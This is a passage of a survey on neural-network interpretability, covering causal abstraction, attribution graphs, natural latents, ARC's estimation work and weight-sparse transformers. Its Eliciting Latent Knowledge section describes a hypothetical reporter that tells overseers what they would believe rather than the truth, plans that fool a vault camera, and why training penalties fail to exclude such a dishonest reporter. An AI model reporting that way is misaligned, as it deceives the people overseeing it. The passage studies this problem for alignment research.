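- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
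- No two inputs produce the same values at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network by the definition researchers use in practice. The adding network shows roughly why. It has 1,000 possible inputs, and by the second assumption each produces a different pattern in the hidden layer. A flexible map can label each pattern with any quantity that depends on the input, such as b + c. After a swap, the map must convert the new labels back into hidden-layer values. By the third assumption, some hidden-layer values produce the output the algorithm requires. The map can return those values, so it performs the computation that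 the researcher attributes to the network.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one if it computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the equality task, the two checks had seemed easy to find with rotations in the first layer and almost impossible to find in the third. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It was still above 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

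The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Ann and Bea went out, and Bea gave the keys to", where the correct next word is "Ann". The algorithm being tested has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task, but the flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps.

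The map failed in one case, with low IIA when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading their order.

### Many explanations of one small network

Another objection applies even to the strictest maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations systematically.

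There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "A or B, but not both", which needs the intermediate values "A or B" and "A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A", which needs neither. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas for networks of this depth. They tested only two against the network and found 159 different ways of matching them to its neurons with an IIA of 100%, including matches for both formulas.

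They also worked in the opposite order, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, or about 45,500 in total. The count can get this high because the same neuron can be read as different operations. For example, if a neuron's value is A + B, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if 1 counts as true, and "A and B" if 1 counts as false.

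Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations. The researchers also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

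These matches link variables to plain groups of neurons, so restricting DAS to rotations would not exclude them. But a tiny network that computes XOR may be an unfair test, because it has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, and many algorithms give the same outputs on all four. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which should rule out many explanations, although it also has far more parts in which to find new ones.

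Two papers suggest that the problem persists in language models but disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input statistics while keeping the task fixed produces different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so they could be several descriptions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is more worrying for an auditor, because their conclusions would depend partly on the software settings.

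### Restricting the map and testing on new cases

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend rotations and other linear maps on the grounds that later layers can easily use information stored linearly. They knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map, though small recurrent networks have stored sequences in a clearly non-linear form. The restriction therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and DAS can't test that assumption if the method is built on it.

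Linear maps can also overfit. The rotation for Alpaca had 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that DAS could not raise IIA in small random networks, but could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes gave a higher IIA than the language model's own accuracy, and they suspect that the map had learned part of the task.

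Some 2026 papers use much tighter restrictions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) assigns each variable a single direction at a given layer and position, and its evaluation uses 100 held-out sentence pairs. With vectors as long as Alpaca's, a direction has only 4,096 numbers. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses no learned map. It simplifies a network by keeping some of its neurons, each of which is its own variable. This avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, but the variables are still unnamed neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, requiring each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates, so that changing the block corresponds to changing the concept.

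*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports, however, that in a competition based on MIB, methods that used non-linear functions during training were substantially better at locating causal variables. A leaderboard that ranks methods by how well their swaps work will tend to favor flexible maps, whether those maps find better variables or perform more of the computation themselves.

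Testing on new kinds of input is a stronger safeguard, because a map that has memorised its training cases should fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. But they think an algorithm explains the network only if it helps to predict behaviour not yet observed. If a model checks a price against two limits, the same internal variables should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. Wu and colleagues report that their alignment held when they changed Alpaca's inputs and instructions.

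A hypothesis can fail this kind of test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The researchers trained rotations on 1,024 pairs of problems for two versions of a language model. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once for one version and eight times for the other. Either these models do not store the carry as a separate variable at that point, or the method failed to find it.

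Nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map or algorithm, although preferring simple ones seems sensible. Researchers argued about the same tradeoff in probes for years without settling it. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. Comparing maps of different complexity may be more informative. In the Pythia experiment, complex maps worked throughout training, simple ones worked only later, and the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find, even though finding it with the most complex map is uninformative.

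Méloux and colleagues also question whether there has to be only one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Several working explanations may be as good as one for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relied on an applicant's race needs more than a working explanation, since two explanations could agree on every tested case but disagree about whether the model used race. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

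All these tests also depend on the swaps being realistic. Hosing down the pavement leaves it wet, as rain often does, but copying part of one activation vector into another can produce a combination that no input would ever cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such unnatural combinations with a wide range of methods. Some are harmless, but others activate parts of the network that normally do nothing, and the swap may then appear to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

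### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis, but nobody has one for most of what a language model does. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its output for one text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) credits the method to two papers from that year, Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al.

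The method first replaces each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to give the same output while using only a few of its units at a time. These units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than the original neurons. Because a transcoder never matches the original layer exactly, the researchers add an error term equal to the original layer's output minus the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for this text. The remaining computation is linear, so they can split it into separate contributions.

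The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the features that were active at each layer and position, the error terms, and the scores of possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

activation of s × (output vector of s · J · input vector of t)

where the matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry information from one to the other. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the edges into a feature add up exactly to its total input. For example, a feature might receive 1.8 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another, −0.6 from a third and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 3.0.

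With the error terms included, the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly for that text, however bad the transcoders are, because the error terms contain whatever the transcoders miss. Even a transcoder that always output zero would pass this check. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features capture the model's computation. A useful measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from errors. The graph doesn't show what produced an error term. Nor does it show why an attention head attended to one token and not another, because the attention patterns were frozen before the tracing began.

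Researchers then cut the graph down to a readable size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features for each text, partly to save memory. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps enough features in the final graph to account for 80% of the effect on the output, and enough edges to account for 95% of the effect that passes along edges. The researchers choose these percentages, which describe how much of the traced graph is kept, not how much of the model's computation anyone understands.

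Like a Bayesian network, an attribution graph has labelled nodes and arrows that never form a cycle, but it describes only one run of the model, whereas the pavement network covers every combination of weather and sprinkler. Features that were inactive for this text do not appear, even if a small change of wording would activate them. A missing edge may only mean that the connection fell below the cutoff, while the missing arrow from season to slipperiness in the pavement network is a claim about the world. The attribution graph also has no conditional probabilities, so nobody can use it to work out a posterior. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that part of an edge does not depend on the text. For a direct connection between two features, this part is the product of their output and input vectors, which the transcoders' weights fix in advance. It comes closest to the permanent arrows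 of a Bayesian network.

The two kinds of graph also respond differently to interventions. Suppose a researcher switches off the features that contributed 1.8 and 1.5 in the example. The total falls from 3.0 to −0.3. In the real model, the feature they feed into would now output zero, but the linear graph would pass on a value of −0.3. Other features in the real model might also become active, and the attention heads might attend to different tokens. An attribution graph therefore gives researchers hypotheses that they still have to test on the original model. When Hanna and Ameisen used such graphs to study whether language models plan rhymes, they required a feature both to predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it and to affect whether the model wrote it.

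Even after a successful test, several explanations may remain possible. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons like those researchers selected with attribution graphs to explain a model's answers. It tested every subset of such a group for language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

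## Translating a network's variables into human concepts

Causal abstraction can only test small models that a researcher has already thought of. A very capable network might predict the world using variables that nobody has thought of, and people would still want answers in their own terms. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studied this problem in an imaginary case where both the network and the person reason with Bayesian networks.

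*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. A trained network called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks actions whose footage they would approve of. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine.

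To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the screen somewhere in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The simplest way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can tell what happened, and to reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that it will also answer correctly when people cannot tell.

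### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose the predictor works by inference in a Bayesian network. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers a joint distribution over all the other nodes, and reads off the second part of the video. The person also has a Bayesian network, but with different nodes. In the report's example, one of the person's nodes represents where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position.

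A reporter could translate between the two. It would go through the positions, find the diamond and check which of the person's options covers that position. If the predictor is uncertain, the reporter can add up probabilities, because the diamond can only be in one place:

P(diamond in the vault) = Σ P(diamond at (x, y, z)), summed over all positions inside the vault.

Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. They contrast it with the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from seeing the two parts of the video and the actions. It uses only that information, not the position nodes.

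Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a screen that shows the camera an undisturbed diamond. The predictor's position nodes give a 98% probability that the diamond is in the robber's pack and a 2% probability that it is still in the vault. When asked how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator gives 2%. The human simulator gives 99.9%, because that is what a person would say after watching the video if they thought one such video in 1,000 hid a perfect theft.

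| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | In the vault | In the vault |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond in place | Gone | In the vault |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because people can label only those reliably. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them. A vault with a human simulator is no safer than one without a reporter, because the search procedure can still pick plans that fool the camera.

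### Better data and extra penalties

One could try to collect labels that a human simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that people do not understand.

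AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that people's understanding would always match the network's. Gradient descent may find useful variables with much less computation than any process people can follow for explaining and testing ideas. People could also adopt whatever Bayesian network predicts best, but that network may have no node they could label as a diamond or a robber.

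Another approach is to penalise something about how the reporter works, so that training favours the direct translator even when both give the same answers. The report considers several penalties and, for each one, finds a case in which it fails.

| What training penalises | Why this might help | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's network is so large that translating it is even more complex |
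| Computation time | A direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done | Human-style inference is easy on the training questions, and translation has to consult a huge number of nodes |
| Use of values that the predictor computes late | A human simulator needs the finished video, which comes last | A robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is |
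| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video nodes, which many predictors share | A human simulator first checks that it has the expected predictor, and gives nonsense answers otherwise |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A human simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | A dishonest reporter also learns to keep its story consistent |

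These failures are hypothetical, and some are more worrying than others. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training questions on which translation is much faster than simulation. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case.

### From the simple case to messy networks

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real trained network would probably mix rules of thumb, logical deduction and different models for different situations, rather than work entirely by inference in one large Bayesian network. They still defend using the purely Bayesian case because they want a training method that works whatever the predictor has learned. A predictor that runs a Bayesian network is logically and physically possible, so the method has to work on it. They would also find it odd if a method worked on realistic predictors but failed on this simpler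 one, since they expect the messiness of realistic predictors to make honest reporting harder, if anything.

This argument can rule out a method but cannot show that one works. A contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022 provides examples. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample that ARC had listed, all of which involved a mismatch between two Bayesian networks. ARC then looked for new counterexamples to the winning proposals, and in some of these the predictor was not a Bayesian network.

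One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal values change only a little. In a series of thefts where the screen goes up faster each time, the direct translator always says that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator changes its answer once the screen is too fast for the camera to catch. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and inserting the word "not" into a sentence is a small internal change that can describe a completely different world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly too, and would be penalised for it.

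Another proposal was to let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's values for each question. This also fails if the predictor keeps a list of claims, because the claim about the diamond could be anywhere in the list, depending on what the predictor worked out first. A third proposal, closer to Pearl, was to change the predictor's internal state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun everything downstream, and see how the reporter's other answers change. ARC comments that this makes most sense if the predictor really is running a Bayesian network.

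If the goal is a guarantee, a single failure in the simple case is enough to reject a method. The method could still work on every network anyone trains, though, if training never produces a predictor like the imaginary one. Christiano and colleagues chose the stricter standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could break down quickly as AI becomes more capable, leaving little time to find replacements. They also think a realistic predictor is "pretty likely" to use something like inference in Bayesian networks among its other strategies. The evidence that transformers track hidden states gives this some support, though it comes mostly from small models trained on artificial data.

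Readers sometimes took the report as a proposal to build AI from Bayesian networks or extract them from neural networks. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the Bayesian network is "just one test case" and that the proposed training methods do not rely on it. ARC also considered predictors that make deductions from premises generated by a neural network. A solution would train an ordinary neural network to answer honestly. Bayesian networks are useful because they let ARC state exactly what the predictor has worked out, what the person would believe, and how the two differ.

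Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching two such models ontology identification. An ontology is the set of variables a person or model uses to represent the world. They did not know whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A real predictor might also contain learned procedures that pursue goals of their own, which the simple case leaves out.

### Variables that two models must share

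ARC's cases assume that two good models of the same world can have very different variables. Wentworth, who argued that labels do not make a learned network readable, has also worked on a theory of when the variables cannot differ this much. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a simple example in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers. Alice wants to know whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to the bias of her die.

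Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify a kind of variable for which the answer is always yes. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, the temperature of a gas in a sealed box is approximately a natural latent between two distant regions of the gas. Measuring either region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

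By the main theorem, if M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R, even if M and R are different variables. Suppose R could still be either 0 or 1 once the value of M is fixed. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so X₁ would sometimes indicate that R is 0 while X₂ indicates that it is 1. But redundancy requires both to give the true value of R every time, so R can have only one value for each value of M.

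Alice's natural latent must be a function of whatever variable Bob uses to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, even if Bob's model has a completely different structure. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's variable would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could equally use X₂. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

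Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with error terms, measured in bits. One term, ε_med, measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent once M is known. The other, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about R that remains after someone sees only X₁ or only X₂. The uncertainty about R that remains once M is known is then at most

ε_med + 2·ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, unless the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority side is seriously in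 doubt for only about 6% of possible biases, and for those the uncertainty is about one bit. The exact calculation gives an ε_red of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority side.

The example is about the majority side because even a long series of flips never reveals the exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal version for the bias itself, using a die. The first 500 rolls and the second 500 give roughly the same estimate of the die's bias, and the two halves are independent once the bias is known. They group the rolls into halves rather than treat each roll as a separate observation because their error bound grows with the number of observations.

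The theory also explains part of the trouble with the anonymous variable H in the rain and sprinkler records. One day's rain does not reveal the season, so the season fails the redundancy condition, and H could be a copy of the rain variable instead. But suppose the program receives the records in blocks of 30 days, that each block falls within a single season, and that the days in a block are independent of each other given the season. With the same probabilities as before, either the rain record or the sprinkler record alone identifies the season more than 99% of the time. The season is now approximately a natural latent. H could still be a copy of the whole rain record, but anyone could recover the season from H by counting the rainy days.

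### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice's guarantee holds only if she and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, they agree on how to divide the observations, and Bob's latent variables explain the whole relationship between the two parts. A natural latent also has to exist, and for many pairs of observations, such as one day's rain and sprinkler use, there isn't one.

The guarantee can fail if the predictions agree only approximately, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) showed. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits each. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to their being independent. Bob is almost certain that they are independent, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to their being identical. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by at most 50 bits, which is tiny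 compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is empty. This may be how models ought to behave, since a single decisive experiment can also change which variables a scientist uses. But it makes the theory harder to apply to a person and a network, whose predictions will never agree exactly.

Another gap concerns variables that remain uncertain even when all the observations are known, such as the exact bias of a coin. Earlier theory covered these variables, but with weaker guarantees. A later proof seemed to show that wherever an approximate natural latent of this random kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so nobody knows how much generality the stricter definition loses.

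The SmartVault is a hard case for the theory because the error terms are averages. Suppose X₁ is a video that shows the diamond in place, and that the diamond is actually missing in one of every 10,000 such cases. The video then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. A bound of 0.12 bits would easily allow a translation that is wrong whenever the diamond is missing but the video shows it in place.

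The guarantee is also only that a function from Bob's variables to Alice's exists, and that function could be very hard to find or compute. If Bob's network stored an encrypted version of the season, the season would still be a function of the stored value, but nobody could recover the season without the key. In ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty, a correct translation likewise exists but is more complicated than a simulation of a person.

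Few tests have been run on neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite indirect evidence that different networks learn similar concepts, such as engineers' ability to merge parts of separately trained networks into one that works. This evidence doesn't measure mediation or redundancy inside a network. Wentworth also looked for natural variables in a small network that generated images of handwritten digits, with some success. Later experiments on image generators looked for more specific variables, such as one that moves a single person's head, with about as much success.

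Wentworth writes in *The Plan* (2025 update) that the theory describes which information has to pass between distant parts of a system but explains much less about how a mind or a network represents it. He describes the problem of representation as wide open. By 2025 it had become part of a broader search for new ideas, which had replaced natural latents as the main focus of the work. A researcher could therefore know that a network must carry information about the temperature of a gas and still not know where in the network to find it.

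A commenter on the update thinks the theory is "overly simplistic and probably basically useless" because it applies one definition, based on a few examples, to all abstractions, when a particular object, such as one tree, and a category, such as trees in general, may need different treatment. The commenter also doubts that concepts like love and humour are natural for a mind built differently from ours. This second objection is serious for translating human values, but much less so for questions about where a diamond is.

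*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current AI systems resemble each other because they learn from data about the human-scale world, collected with human instruments and theories. It concludes that their similarity is weak evidence that any capable system would learn the same objective set of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't depend on such a set, but the hope that natural latents are common enough to be useful does rely on this kind of evidence.

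### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC's more recent work tries to get useful numbers out of a network without translating its variables first. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a million, testing it on 5,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss the problem. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such behavior from the weights alone.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) solve a basic version of this problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers without attention. The weights are random but known, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the task is to find the network's average output. The standard method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs.

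Wu and colleagues instead calculate how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. They summarise each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and alternates between two steps:

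1. At each matrix of weights, it multiplies the cumulants by the weights. This step is exact.
2. At each nonlinear function, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials and uses them to compute the new cumulants. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order K.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Suppose two ReLU units receive independent Gaussian inputs with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each unit's output then has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A third unit adds the first output to −0.5 times the second, and the total has an average of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43. These calculations are exact. But the third unit's average output after its own ReLU depends on the whole shape of the total's distribution. Treating the total as Gaussian gives 0.37, while the correct answer is 0.32. Correcting for skewness, which the third-order cumulant measures, lowers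 the estimate to 0.36.

In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of inputs that are only weakly related, so the totals are much closer to Gaussian and the corrections are small. For networks of fixed depth, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. To get this result, Wu and colleagues had to treat a unit's relation to itself separately, because a unit's variance does not become small in a wide network the way the covariance between different units does. Without this and one other adjustment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

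The procedure resembles belief propagation, except that only the inputs are random and there is no evidence to reason backwards from.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. Wu and colleagues also compared the two methods on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer by counting arithmetic operations. Their best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Nobody knows whether any method of this kind can match sampling on very deep random networks. ARC has also not optimised the current code, so it often takes longer to run than sampling.

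The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. When that probability is below about 1 in 5,695, sampling with 5,695 inputs is less accurate than guessing zero. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million.

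These results are for random networks, which do nothing useful. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the missing inductive step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the current method leaves them out. ARC hopes to give the method "advice" about which ones to track and to revise the advice at every training step.

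Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the network stops being random.

Nobody has worked out what the advice should contain. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher suggests that it might be a compressed description of how the network came about. For AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, a short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine all the weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so the advice might have to include longer programs that run faster.

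The plan has other gaps. Real inputs to a language model do not follow a known formula, so ARC would have to estimate their distribution from examples. Someone also has to define the catastrophe whose probability the method estimates. If the definition mentions whether a diamond is in a vault, the network's variables have to be translated into that concept, as they did for the reporter. But the researcher is most immediately concerned about learned structure. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of it, and the researcher would regard continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

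## Training deep networks to have a sparse or labelled structure

Most of the methods so far study a network after ordinary training. Engineers can also change the training so that gradient descent produces a network with some of the properties that make the pavement network readable. They have mainly tried to produce networks with few connections and named variables.

### Transformers with few connections

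At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict Python code with nearly all weights exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every step of gradient descent, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at the start, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

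A neuron in a transformer with sparse weights can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many entries. One also can't rotate the residual stream freely, as one can in an ordinary transformer, because that would replace many of the zero weights with nonzero ones.

To measure whether this helps, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. Every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream is a node with a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value. Gradient descent sets the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. The size of a circuit is the number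 of nonzero weights between its remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task.

### Two circuits explained

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

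1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.
3. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

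People still had to name the neurons. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained took about a day of a researcher's work, and some nodes had other meanings in other code. The main components of one circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think someone might have been able to find this circuit by reading the weights, without starting from a task, but they doubt this for the other two.

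One of those decides whether to close one square bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding text and closes two if the average is high enough. Suppose, to simplify, that the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list has 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model closes only one bracket.

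The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model. Similarly capable dense models made it too. The confirmed prediction is much better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the long lists were a new kind of input, and a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed on them.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller, and one sparse model showed no advantage. The pruning also found circuits for things the model did not do.

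In one task, the model had to continue phrases like "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" for male names and "she" for female ones. About 10 nodes were enough. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, so the choice of which nodes to remove had created the behaviour.

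Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, where two rules for choosing the pronoun give the same answer. One rule is to match the gender of the first name, and the other is to choose the opposite gender to the second. The model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have followed the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of these produced circuits that followed the second rule.

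Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The version tested set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Drori suspects that using averages would give more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggests a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to remove. A circuit that works only because certain removals cancel each other out would fail this test.

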